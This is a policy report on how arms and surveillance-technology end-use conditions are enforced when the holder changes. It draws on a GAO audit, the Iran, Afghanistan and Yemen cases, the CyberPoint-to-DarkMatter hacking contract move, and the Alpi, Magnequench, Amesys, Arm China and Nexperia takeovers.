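When an inspector finds a problem, the State Department is supposed to investigate. GAO's 2025 audit assessed how well it had done so for arms supplied by one government to another, and covered incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. GAO reviewed DSCA's list of potential violations, examined 12 incidents closely, interviewed military staff at 10 embassies and visited five countries. It chose the 12 incidents for variety, so they may not be typical.

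DSCA's list held 158 incidents in February 2025. GAO's figures give this breakdown:

| State of the case | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Open, with some information on progress | 20 |
| Open, with none | 33 |
| Closed, with a clear finding | 32 |
| Closed, with some information but no clear finding | 30 |
| Closed, with no finding recorded | 43 |

The State Department had known about 23 of the 53 open cases for more than three years. Fewer than a third of the 105 closed cases had a clear finding on the list. The department may have reached conclusions in others without recording them there, since it had confirmed violations in two cases without updating their entries.

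In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The entry gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated it. Another entry, from February 2020, concerned the alleged transfer of an American military vehicle to a terrorist organisation. The case was still open five years later, and the official responsible did not remember it.

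The real number of incidents is probably higher than 158. GAO found three missing from the list that people had reported directly to the State Department. Embassy staff also told GAO they used their own judgement about what to report. If a storeroom had the wrong lock, some would ask the recipient to fix the problem before treating it as a potential violation. A Pentagon official said staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices, to avoid harming relations with the recipient country.

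The trouble with records arose partly because the State Department moved responsibility for these investigations from one office to another around 2019. In July 2024, its manual still made the old office responsible for reporting violations to Congress, and by September 2025 the manual named no office. To answer GAO's questions, officials searched their email, which the department could lose when someone left. A supplying government can therefore lose track of a condition even if the recipient never changes.

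### Reports to Congress and new sales

The department must report possible substantial violations to Congress promptly and unauthorised transfers immediately. Officials told GAO that they usually waited to confirm a violation before considering a report. They had reported three violations since January 2019, none of which the department judged substantial. One concerned poor security, and the other two concerned American vehicles that a hostile armed group was operating in the same country. Officials could not confirm whether they had told Congress about five other apparently unauthorised transfers on DSCA's list.

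While the 12 sampled incidents were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved. This figure doesn't show that the approvals were improper, because an investigation is not a finding of guilt and a minor breach doesn't make a country ineligible for more arms. In one case, involving an aircraft, the department decided that there had been no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use it. In another, it confirmed that an unauthorised group was using American vehicles. It could not give GAO any documents on findings or actions for the other ten, so officials deciding on a new sale could not have relied on the files to tell minor cases from serious ones.

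The department does sometimes act. After confirming an unauthorised transfer in a case outside the sample, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

In a response published with the audit, the State Department agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations and did not dispute the figures. It said it would write guidance on which incidents embassies should report, set steps and deadlines for investigations, and name the responsible office in its manual. It also promised to record its findings, share them with the Pentagon, and set procedures for deciding what to report to Congress. The department added that some of the guidance would cover the extra resources needed to carry it out. GAO's web page for the audit lists all six recommendations as still open.

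GAO did not sort the incidents by whether the holder had changed owners or governments. Doing so would have been hard because DSCA's regional managers record incidents differently, which already makes trends difficult to see. The audit therefore cannot show whether violations are more common after a change of ownership. It does show that conditions often go unenforced even when ownership has not changed, so a violation under a new owner is not necessarily a result of the change.

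### Iran: aircraft that needed parts, and rifles that did not

Three well-known cases show what can happen to arms when their holder changes. None is a company sale, but they help show how much control a supplier keeps once it can no longer send an inspector.

By the time the shah of Iran fell in early 1979, the United States had delivered 79 F-14 fighters to his air force. The Iranian state continued under its new rulers, and on the usual view it was still bound by its promises about American arms. In November students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and President Carter stopped shipments of military spare parts.

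The F-14 was a complicated aircraft, and Iran had depended on American companies for parts and much of the skilled maintenance. Its air force kept some flying by stripping others, buying parts on the black market and learning to make some components itself. Iran used the F-14s in its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, though many were out of action at any one time. A few were still flying in the 2020s.

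The American embargo was never complete. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly supplied Iran with anti-tank missiles and parts for its American-made air-defence system, in what became the Iran-Contra affair. The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, which created a new supply of surplus parts. The Pentagon had many of the planes shredded, and Congress restricted the sale of parts, to keep the parts from reaching Iran.

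Before the revolution, Iran had obtained a licence to manufacture the G3, a rifle produced by the West German company Heckler & Koch. The factory, tools and trained workers were all in Iran, so the new government could keep making G3s without German help. Iran's state arms industry was still producing its own versions decades later.

West Germany could refuse to send more machinery or technical advice, but that would not stop a working production line. The rifles did not yet exist when Germany approved the licence, so an inspector could not have counted them then. The F-14 sale had left Iran dependent on its supplier in a way that the rifle licence had not. Restrictions in a manufacturing licence may still bind the state after a revolution, but the supplier has much less power to enforce them.

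### Afghanistan: what the Taliban could use

The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021. The Pentagon later estimated that about $7 billion of equipment the United States had supplied to Afghan forces remained in the country, including more than 300,000 weapons and 40,000 vehicles. The Taliban had signed none of the agreements that came with this equipment. The United States did not recognise them as Afghanistan's government, and its embassy staff had left, so nobody could carry out the yearly inventory of night-vision devices.

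Aircraft were again the hardest equipment to keep in use. In early 2021, American advisers warned that without contractors to maintain them, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft types would stay fit for combat for more than a few months. The contractors left that year, before the government fell. Afghan pilots then flew dozens of aircraft to neighbouring countries, and American troops disabled many of those left at Kabul airport. The Taliban flew some helicopters, but an American-made Black Hawk crashed in Kabul during training in September 2022.

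Rifles needed far less support. A fighter who already knew how to use a rifle could use an American M16, and ammunition was easy to find. Night-vision devices needed little more than batteries. American weapons from Afghan stocks later turned up with militants in Pakistan, though neither the United States nor the former Afghan government had agreed to send them there.

The loss of foreign maintenance therefore most affected the equipment that was already hardest to operate. It had little effect on the small, portable items that Golden Sentry treats as especially easy to divert. The serial numbers in American records might help an investigator trace one of these items after it was found, but the United States could not use them to disable it.

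### Yemen: the original buyer stayed in place

In 2015, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began a military campaign in Yemen against the Houthis, an armed movement that had taken the capital. In 2019, investigations by CNN and Amnesty International found that the two countries had passed foreign-made arms, including American armoured vehicles, to allied militias. CNN also found that some American vehicles had reached the Houthis.

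The Gulf governments had themselves accepted the American terms, which forbade transfers without written consent, and they were still bound by them. But the militias had made no promises to the United States, which had no inspectors among them.

Armoured vehicles need tyres, engine parts and mechanics, so in principle the United States had some control over how long they would run. But a wealthy sponsor can provide a militia with parts and repairs. To cut the militia off, the United States would have had to restrict supplies to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, both major customers and military partners. It was easier to deny official support for vehicles the Houthis had captured, though they could still drive a vehicle until it broke down or take parts from another one. The United States had less control over rifles and ammunition, which were usable from the start.

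### When spare parts work as enforcement

A supplier that controls spare parts can act without a court or an inspector. This works best when the equipment breaks down often, nobody else makes the parts, and the holder has not stockpiled them. The F-14 met the first two conditions fairly well, yet Iran flew some of its planes for over forty years. A supplier that cuts off parts can therefore expect the number of working machines to fall, but not all of them to stop immediately.

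Cutting off support can also disable equipment that is not being misused. If Alder stopped repairing Cedar's cameras because Dogwood had turned some of them on a prison, the cameras on the coast would eventually fail too. Until then, Dogwood could use all forty as it liked. The cut-off would not bring any cameras back or stop Dogwood's engineers from taking one apart to learn how it works. Threatening a cut-off may achieve more than carrying it out, since an owner who expects years of parts and upgrades has a reason to keep the supplier happy. After a cut-off, the owner loses that reason unless the supplier offers a way to restore support.

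The supplier must also be willing to use its power to withhold parts. The United States withheld parts from Iran after relations collapsed, and even then it made secret exceptions. It has been slower to act against friendly governments.

### How far these cases apply to company sales

Company takeovers resemble the three cases in one practical respect, because how equipment changes hands doesn't affect what it needs from abroad. After either a revolution or a share purchase, a rifle factory can keep working and a fighter jet can run short of parts.

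The comparison is poor in other ways. Everyone knew about the Iranian revolution and the fall of Kabul, and the United States could respond at once. Alder might not know about a share sale and could go on sending Cedar parts and trainers. A takeover can therefore leave the supplier with more power over the recipient than a revolution would, but with less reason to consider using it.

A typical corporate buyer is also more likely to honour Cedar's promises than the Taliban were to honour the old government's. The Taliban had been fighting the United States for twenty years and had little to fear from an American fine. Dogwood presumably wants to keep the business it bought running, and it may have customers, bank accounts and other suppliers that it could lose by breaking the rules.

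If Dogwood did want to misuse the technology, though, it would find that easier. Afghan pilots and mechanics fled or went into hiding when the government fell, but Cedar's trained operators would probably stay in their jobs and might still be entitled to help under Alder's contract.

The Yemen case most resembles a different kind of transaction, in which Cedar lends the cameras to a sister company without asking anyone. Cedar's owner doesn't change and Cedar remains answerable for its promise, but other people are using the equipment. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a Gulf government arming an ally in a war has motives that few companies share.

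These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often corporate buyers break end-use conditions, but they are more useful for judging what a supplier could do about a buyer that did. Alder's thermal cameras would probably need more outside support than the rifle and less than the fighter jet, since they could run for years without help but would eventually need repairs that Cedar might not be able to do itself.

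## What happened when a licensed hacking service moved from an American firm to an Emirati one?

Hacking tools need constant upkeep because software companies keep fixing the flaws that the tools exploit. Skilled people do most of this upkeep, and they can change employers. In late 2015 and early 2016, the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) moved its contracts for a hacking service from CyberPoint, an American company with State Department approval, to DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor. DarkMatter hired several of CyberPoint's managers, who continued the work in the same building without that approval.

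A contract moved from the American firm to the Emirati one, and staff followed it, but neither company bought the other. It was as if Cedar's government had given Alder's training work to Dogwood and Alder's trainers had gone to work there.

Much of the evidence comes from a statement that three of the managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, accepted under oath. It is part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which prosecutors postponed the case and agreed to drop it if the men met certain terms. The statement does not name the companies, but the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* to each man, part of a 2022 settlement, names them.

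### What CyberPoint and the UAE had agreed

CyberPoint began providing cyber services to the UAE in about 2009. One contract, codenamed Raven, covered what the statement calls computer network exploitation, collecting information by getting into computers and accounts without permission. Many members of the Raven team had worked for American intelligence agencies. The team worked in secure facilities, apart from colleagues who helped the UAE defend its networks.

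This help counted as a defence service, so CyberPoint needed a technical assistance agreement. CyberPoint, the Emirati agency it served and the UAE government all signed. The last agreement, from January 2014, had three main limits:

- The parties would obey American export law and would not "target or exploit U.S. Persons". That term covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone else in the United States.
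- The parties and their employees would not pass goods, services, information or data to a third party without the State Department's consent.
- A US government agency had to approve the release of any material about hacking or code-breaking.

Accounts differ on how much hacking the agreement allowed. *Opinion and Order* (Immergut, 2025), a federal judge's ruling in a later lawsuit, describes CyberPoint's licences as covering only defensive work, but this description summarises the plaintiff's complaint, which the court had to treat as true at that stage. The sworn statement says the team could lawfully provide its hacking services if it complied with the agreement. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) cites a Reuters report that the agreement allowed CyberPoint to help collect information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE. The sworn statement is probably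 more accurate. If so, the conditions restricted a service that was already offensive.

### The same terminals, a new employer

In October 2015 DarkMatter offered the three men jobs with large pay rises, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, the *Information*. DarkMatter did not have enough hacking expertise of its own. CyberPoint ended the men's employment on December 31, at their request or the UAE's, and in January they became managers at DarkMatter. Their new group, Cyber Intelligence-Operations, used the same building, terminals and computer systems that they had used at CyberPoint. According to testimony that Immergut cites, the men were formally on loan to an Emirati government group, though they had DarkMatter email addresses and benefits.

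In December 2015 and February 2016, before the three men left CyberPoint, its employees and lawyers warned them and others, orally and in writing, that the company's agreement would not cover anyone who joined DarkMatter. They said that anyone who did would need their own approval from DDTC and could not use CyberPoint's restricted information without permission. The three men did not seek a second legal opinion. DarkMatter's lawyers took part in discussions about the move but did not advise them on the American arms rules. The men never applied for approval, and neither they nor DarkMatter obtained it.

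In January and February 2016, staff from both companies worked side by side. CyberPoint repeatedly told its employees not to share controlled information with DarkMatter. But the three men kept using that information and got CyberPoint employees to reveal details of the team's work, though some employees protested.

The operation then grew as the three men recruited former colleagues with talk of higher pay and a bigger hacking budget, and DarkMatter hired people from around the world. Baier bought hacking tools from American companies, including one for about $750,000. The group turned the tools into systems that could get into a phone without its owner doing anything, and used them in thousands of operations.

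An inspector who visited in January 2016 would have noticed a problem only if she asked who employed the team. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls requires 60 days' notice before a foreign takeover, but not when a foreign company merely hires an American company's managers, so the directorate depended on each American to ask for approval.

### Which conditions survived the move

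| Condition | Status after the move | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Americans need approval to provide a defence service | In force, whoever employs them | The three men worked without approval |
| No passing of restricted information to third parties without consent | In force for the signatories, but DarkMatter had not signed | The three men obtained and used the information while at DarkMatter |
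| US approval before anyone releases material on hacking | The same | Prosecutors alleged that the men obtained protected information without the necessary approval |
| No targeting of US persons | DarkMatter had never agreed to it, and CyberPoint no longer did the work | The group took data from computers in the United States |

It is unclear whether the ban on targeting US persons still bound the UAE government after the agreement ended. One clause preserved provisions that refer to the US government. The limit on passing information to third parties should have survived under that clause because it mentions the State Department's consent. The ban on targeting, as prosecutors quoted it, mentions no government, so it may have ended with the agreement.

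General criminal law filled part of the gap, because prosecutors could charge DarkMatter's managers with conspiring to break into computers whether or not the company had signed the agreement. But prosecutors could act only after learning of a crime, while the agreement gave the State Department a say before the work began.

The UAE government had signed the agreement and remained the customer throughout, although a new agency replaced the one CyberPoint had served. Its signature was little help because the government itself moved the work to a contractor outside the agreement. A signature from the recipient's government had looked like the most durable safeguard against a company sale, since the government's promise could outlast a change of contractor. The criminal case named neither the UAE government nor DarkMatter as a defendant.

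### When staff are the technology

DarkMatter could take over a building and its computers, but it still needed people who knew how to use them. Employees leaving CyberPoint would keep what they had learned there, even if the company told them to leave its restricted documents behind.

American law deals with this by controlling the service as well as the information. Gericke needed approval before using his experience from CyberPoint to help the UAE build or run a controlled system. This rule applied wherever he worked, even if his employer had signed no agreement. Van Grack and Folio, former Justice Department lawyers, report that a senior department official cited the case as an example of policing the transfer of "human knowledge".

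The rule has a large gap because it applies to Americans rather than to the skills themselves. Gericke was an American citizen until February 2017, and the State Department's charge against him stops that month, though he stayed in the hacking group until November 2018. DarkMatter also hired people who were neither American nor Emirati, and they did not need this approval to provide a service. Emirati officials whom CyberPoint had trained also kept their knowledge.

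*US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License*, a note on the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that Americans working for foreign companies had also long been unsure how to apply for approval. DDTC published instructions only in January 2020, two months after the period covered by the charges. Still, CyberPoint had told the three men that they needed approval, and they could have asked DDTC how to get it. An application might have stopped some of the work, because the State Department later said it would not have approved all of it.

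In September 2021 the House intelligence committee backed a bill to bar former intelligence employees from certain jobs for 30 months after leaving the government, and Congress enacted a version the next year. Such a ban would probably not have prevented this move. Adams had joined CyberPoint in 2010 and Baier in 2012, so their 30 months would have run out before DarkMatter approached them. Gericke had never worked in intelligence. The ban covers the first years after government service, but the problem here arose when people moved from one contractor to another.

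### The penalties

In August 2019 DDTC told the FBI that the group's work on its two main phone-hacking systems was a defence service and needed approval. On September 14, 2021, prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to break the arms export rules and conspiring to commit computer and access-device fraud. Under the agreement filed with the charges, Baier would pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1.685 million.

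Those figures match the statement's minimum estimates of what each man gained from the work after American income tax. The penalty therefore took back their earnings but added little or nothing more. Van Grack and Folio call the deal "extraordinarily lenient" because prosecutors rarely offer such agreements to individuals in export cases and the men had received clear warnings.

The limits on future work were stricter. The men can never again work for the UAE's security services, any private company that hacks for them, or a successor to such a company. While the agreement lasted, normally three years, they also had to tell prosecutors if they changed jobs or their employer changed owners.

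The U.S. Department of State (2022) announced its own settlements that August. Each man accepted a three-year debarment from any transaction covered by the arms rules. After three years, the ban continues until he applies for reinstatement and gets approval. The settlements imposed no additional fine. A fine would have cost the men little extra, because prosecutors had agreed to subtract any State Department fine from their own penalty.

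### Loujain AlHathloul's lawsuit

AlHathloul is a Saudi activist who campaigned for women's right to drive. In December 2021 she sued DarkMatter and the three men in a federal court in Oregon. She alleges that they hacked her iPhone in 2017 and that the hack helped the UAE arrest her in March 2018 and send her to Saudi Arabia. She says interrogators there tortured her and mentioned details of her private communications.

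The lawsuit has so far been mostly about whether an American court can hear it. Immergut dismissed the first version in March 2023 because the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. AlHathloul then added the allegation that the hackers had taken data from her phone while she was at a conference in the United States, between November 28 and December 2, 2017.

In an opinion unsealed in August 2025, Judge Immergut let the computer-fraud claims proceed without deciding whether the hack took place. The judge relied on the alleged theft of data during the visit and on DarkMatter's use of American hacking tools and services. Immergut dismissed a claim under the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law.

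The defendants asked for permission to appeal immediately. DarkMatter Group's *Defendants' Joint Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal* (2025) argues that AlHathloul accuses them only of failing to stop tracking a phone she chose to bring to the United States. In its answer to the complaint, filed that October, DarkMatter Group (2025) admitted that the three men had become its employees, but denied hacking AlHathloul and rejected her account of the project's move from CyberPoint.

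EFF, the digital-rights group that represents AlHathloul, still described her suit as current in November 2026 on its page *AlHathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2022). No court is known to have ruled on whether DarkMatter hacked her. Jurisdiction remains a serious obstacle in such cases. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a California judge threw out a similar suit against the spyware maker NSO Group on September 30.

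CyberPoint's old agreement banned targeting anyone in the United States, so it would have protected AlHathloul during her five-day visit. But by then the work was being done by DarkMatter, which had never promised to respect that ban.

### Did the law work?

The approval requirement arguably still had an effect after the move. It followed the three men to a foreign company that had signed nothing. CyberPoint's warnings gave prosecutors evidence that the men knew the rule, and the men lost what they had earned. The rules may also have influenced people who were never prosecuted. Some CyberPoint employees objected to sharing information, and Van Grack and Folio report that some team members left rather than work for DarkMatter, though their reasons may have varied. The two lawyers expect later prosecutions to be easier, because people doing similar work can no longer plausibly claim ignorance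 of the law.

But the charges came more than five and a half years after the move and covered nearly four years of work. According to Van Grack and Folio, unhappy employees, public interest groups and journalists began to expose the project in 2017. The men's settlements could not require DarkMatter or the UAE to give up the hacking systems, because neither was a party.

The phone maker's ordinary software updates did more to disable those systems during that period than export law did, weakening the first in 2016 and the second in August 2017. Like Iran's F-14s, the systems needed replacement parts from abroad, which American companies were willing to sell. The charging document describes purchases from companies around the world until July 2019.

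It is hard to tell who has the capability now. The sworn statement mentions "related successor companies" of DarkMatter but does not name them or specify what they took over. It is therefore not evidence linking the hacking group to any particular company operating today, including G42, the Emirati AI company involved in later agreements on American chips. DarkMatter was still defending AlHathloul's lawsuit in October 2025.

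The end-use conditions mostly failed in this case. Punishing the managers may discourage others from taking similar jobs, but it did not keep the 2014 limits in force while the group was choosing and hacking its targets.

### Did the change of contractor cause the violations?

Some of the misuse may have started before the move to DarkMatter. Former team members told Reuters that, while still under CyberPoint, they had targeted a human rights activist and another foreign government, and had collected Americans' communications. Another news report said those communications included emails from Michelle Obama, then the First Lady. If these accounts are right, the ban on targeting Americans was already failing under CyberPoint, which had agreed to it. The accounts come from journalism rather than court findings, and the charges concerned only the men's work for DarkMatter.

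Van Grack and Folio think these reports help explain the lenient deal. The men could have argued that their work at DarkMatter resembled their work at CyberPoint, which they had believed was lawful.

The conditions may even have caused the change of contractor. A customer that finds an American licence too restrictive has a reason to hire a company without one. Van Grack and Folio hint at this, writing that the transfer to DarkMatter came "perhaps not coincidentally" after team members had raised concerns about collecting Americans' data. The sworn statement gives no reason for the UAE's decision, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the UAE changed contractors to escape the conditions and would have resisted a rule that made them binding on any new contractor.

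There is better evidence that the move removed a check on the team. CyberPoint had trained its staff in the export rules and objected when the three men ignored them. DarkMatter's lawyers did not warn the men about those rules, and the men now had Americans working under them.

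## What happens when the company holding the technology is bought?

The UAE's hacking work moved from CyberPoint to another company. More often, the company keeps the technology and its shareholders sell their shares. Governments then rely less on promises about use than on rules about the sale itself. The buyer may need permission or have to promise to keep a factory in the country.

The sale of Cedar involves somebody else's technology, held under conditions set abroad. Of the companies in the five cases below, only Arm China was in that position, and the others owned what they made. The cases are still useful for judging whether a government or a supplier notices a new owner and whether it can respond.

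### Alpi Aviation: a sale reported two years late

Alpi Aviation, a small firm in Pordenone, northern Italy, makes light aircraft and the Strix, a 10-kilogram surveillance drone that the Italian air force has flown in Afghanistan. Italy's "golden power" law lets the government block or set conditions on foreign purchases of defence companies, so a company like Alpi has to report a sale.

In 2018 a Hong Kong company, Mars (HK) Information Technology, bought 75 percent of Alpi. Mars was then five months old, according to Decode39, an Italian news site on foreign affairs. Italy's financial police later traced its ownership through several layers of holding companies and concluded that the real buyers were two Chinese state-owned groups. The ownership chain also led to the management committee of a development zone in the city of Wuxi, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American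 research group.

Italy's Defence Ministry learned of the sale of the drone maker Alpi only two years later, when its officials asked about it, according to a police statement reported in Defense News' *Italian police raid drone maker over alleged Chinese takeover* (2021). The police alleged that the buyers wanted Alpi only for its know-how and planned to move production to Wuxi. They also said that Alpi had sent a drone to a 2019 trade fair in Shanghai labelled as a "model aircraft". Six managers, three of them Chinese nationals, were accused of breaking the golden-power and arms-export laws, according to Decode39's *Italian drone maker under investigation after Chinese takeover*. Alpi's lawyers denied that anyone had broken the law and called the sale transparent.

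Some of the evidence for a secret plot is weak. The police pointed out that Mars had paid €3,995,000 for shares with a nominal value of €45,000, but nominal value is a bookkeeping figure that has little to do with what a business is worth. Italian investors later paid a fixed €4 million for the whole company, with more to follow if drone sales went well. The Wire China, a business magazine, also questioned how secret the sale had been. Italian companies file changes of shareholder in a public register, so a sale can be on record without anyone at the ministry having read about it.

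In March 2022 Mario Draghi's government ordered Mars to sell its stake within a year and barred it from voting its shares in the meantime. It decided not to impose a fine, which could have reached €280 million. The government had considered allowing the purchase with conditions, but rejected this because monitoring them would have been "extremely onerous, if not prohibitive, as well as particularly invasive", according to an official report quoted by Decode39. It judged it easier to reverse the takeover than to check what a new owner did inside a firm of about two dozen people.

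Reversing the takeover was slow. In June 2023, three months late, Mars transferred its shares to Moreno Stinat, one of Alpi's founders, who pledged them back to Mars as security. Italian law by default lets the holder of a pledge vote the shares, and Decode39 concluded that Mars would go on setting the rules. That may overstate Mars's control, since Draghi's decree had barred Mars from voting and the board no longer included any Chinese nationals. But Mars kept a say in who could buy the company next. When a group of Italian investors agreed to buy Stinat's stake in July 2025, the deal depended on Mars consenting and releasing its pledge, according to a stock-exchange notice (RedFish LongTerm Capital, *La controllata Movinter S.p.A. sigla in modalità club deal, con altri investitori*, 2025). The sale closed that October after a golden-power review, according to a second notice from RedFish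 (2025).

The Defence Ministry kept buying from Alpi throughout. Ministero della Difesa's *Ordine di servizio 2026* (2026), an internal order, refers to a framework contract for Strix drones signed in December 2024 and an order for six systems the following April, when Mars still held its pledge. In an earlier document, the ministry argued for giving Alpi a seven-year contract without an open tender and noted that each system lasts at least ten years. A government that needs spare parts from a company for a decade can't easily put it out of business because of who owns its shares.

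The drones are therefore still made in Italy, under Italian owners. Decode39 states that Chinese parties permanently obtained Alpi's know-how, but the police had alleged only a plan to move production, and no public evidence shows what, if anything, the buyers copied. Returning the shares would not have recovered any designs they had already copied.

### Magnequench: a promise with an end date

In 1982 General Motors was one of three groups that independently discovered magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. These magnets are small and very strong, which makes them useful in car motors and guided weapons. The company built a plant to make them in Anderson, Indiana, and called the business Magnequench. In 1995 it sold Magnequench to two Chinese firms and an American investment group led by Sextant.

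The American government knew about this sale beforehand. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, allowed it on a condition that sources describe differently. Heritage Foundation's *Magnequench*, a critical history from a conservative think tank, says that the buyers could not move equipment or jobs out of the United States for ten years. The World (2016), a public radio programme, says that the company had to stay in the country for at least five years. It also repeats a claim that the whole operation was gone the day after that period ended.

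The dates in that story are hard to reconcile. The World says the Bush administration declined to interfere as the deadline approached, but five years from 1995 ended in 2000, and that administration took office in January 2001. The owners had also been investing in Indiana. *Company Profile* (2000), a company timeline, records more than $30 million spent on expanding the Anderson plant over the four years after the sale.

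None of this rules out copying, because a ban on removing machines does not stop anyone from building the same machines elsewhere. Heritage argues that the owners "reinterpreted" the condition, and later accounts describe a duplicate production line in China that started up while Anderson was still running.

Magnequench moved production out of Indiana in stages in the early 2000s. Nearly all its American manufacturing went to Mexico, Singapore and above all China, according to In These Times' *Magnet Consolidation Threatens Both US Jobs and Security*. The owners were free to leave if the agreement's term was five years, but if it was ten, they left early and the government let them. No public copy of the agreement is known. Jerome (2023) requested the file from the Treasury under freedom-of-information law (*CFIUS review of 1995 Magnequench sale (Department of Treasury)*), and the department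 estimated that it would finish the request in June 2024.

The evidence on Magnequench fits a promise that was too short and too narrow better than it fits the common account, in which a Chinese buyer broke its word. A ten-year version of the promise remains possible, though. Either way, the US government knew who the buyers were from the first day.

### Amesys: the same product under another name

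In 2007, when Western governments were repairing relations with Libya, the French company Amesys signed a contract to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government a system called Eagle, which could collect and search internet traffic across the country. After Tripoli fell in August 2011, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found the company's name in the abandoned monitoring centre. By then, Amesys belonged to Bull, a French computer maker.

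The French government maintained that Eagle had not needed an export licence, so Libya is not known to have promised France anything about how it would use Eagle. Human rights groups filed a criminal complaint, and in 2012 Bull announced that it would sell the business. Former Amesys managers took it over through a new firm, Nexa Technologies, with a sister company in Dubai, and Eagle became Cerebro.

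In 2017 the French magazine *Télérama* reported that the new companies had sold the system to Egypt in 2014, when the country's military-backed government was jailing its opponents. The states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed in December 2013 to control this kind of surveillance equipment, but the European Union did not apply the change until the end of 2014. Nexa reportedly asked French officials whether it needed a licence for Egypt, and they replied that it did not.

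In 2021 French investigating judges placed both companies and several managers under formal investigation for complicity in torture, a step that comes before any decision to hold a trial. An appeals court later cancelled the formal investigation of Nexa and its managers.

Eagle was not subject to an end-use condition, so the sale could not have removed one. Sigma-Aldrich had to answer for its seller's unlicensed exports, whereas Eagle's buyer inherited a scandal but no breached licence. The sale separated Bull from the product, while the engineers who understood the product stayed with it, much as happened when CyberPoint's managers went to DarkMatter.

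### Arm China: a majority that could not remove the chief executive

The British company Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary for $775 million to investors led by the Chinese private equity firm Hopu. The new joint venture, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs to Chinese customers.

In June 2020, Arm China's board voted seven to one to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest involving an investment fund. Wu denied wrongdoing and stayed. He was the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, and in China a document bearing the seal generally binds the company. Arm and Hopu agreed with each other and together held most of the shares, but they could not get their own candidates into the job until April 2022, when the local authorities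 registered a new legal representative.

Arm gave up its majority stake in its Chinese joint venture, Arm China, in 2018. In 2020, though nobody had bought the company that year, Arm found that even together with the majority shareholder it could not direct Arm China. Arm later moved most of its economic interest in the venture to its own parent, the Japanese group SoftBank. Before its shares went on sale in New York in 2023, Arm warned investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China. The venture brought in about 24 percent of Arm's revenue that year, and Arm depended on it for information about sales to Chinese customers.

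A supplier in that position has contractual rights but cannot easily tell whether they are being respected, and it has good reason not to cut off a quarter of its income. The public evidence showed that Arm China had promoted processors of its own, which is different from breaching a licence. It did not establish the claim, made by some commentators in 2021, that Arm China had stolen Arm's designs.

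Export law still had some effect because it applied to Arm rather than to Wu. In late 2022 the *Financial Times* reported that Arm would not offer its most powerful server designs to Chinese customers because it expected the British and American governments to refuse permission. A licensor that releases new designs every year can withhold future ones, but Arm couldn't take back the designs it had already delivered to China.

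### Nexperia: an owner without control

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips in enormous numbers for cars and household electronics. Chinese investors bought it from the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took control over the next two years. At the time, the Netherlands had no general law for screening such purchases, and Wingtech is not known to have made any binding promise about where Nexperia's technology could go.

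The first restrictions came from the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Wingtech on its Entity List on December 2, 2024 (Baker McKenzie, *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia*, 2025). American exporters may supply the foreign parties on this list only with a licence. Nexperia was not listed, but on September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. This included Nexperia, which Wingtech owned outright.

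The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act without nationalising Nexperia. Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) reported that no minister had used the 1952 law before, and that there were fears the company could be used to move intellectual property to China. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, while production carried on, as the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains.

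The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, went further after members of Nexperia's board asked it to step in. It suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote. It also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a court-appointed administrator, according to *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that ministers had no part in the court case. The judges also said on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, that the minister's order played no role in their decision.

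The Dutch government said that it had acted on its own evidence about Nexperia's chief executive, but the American rule may also have mattered. Court papers released that October showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the company would probably have to replace him to win an exemption.

Karremans suspended the order in November 2025, though reporting duties and the court's measures stayed in place. Dutch News' *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the judges ordered an investigation into how the company had been run and kept the chief executive suspended.

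By then the company had split in practice. China had restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, and the Dutch side had stopped sending them wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Chinese side found other wafers, and one of its executives said it had gone from the cut-off to mass production on large 12-inch wafers in under 11 months, according to Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-owned *China Daily*.

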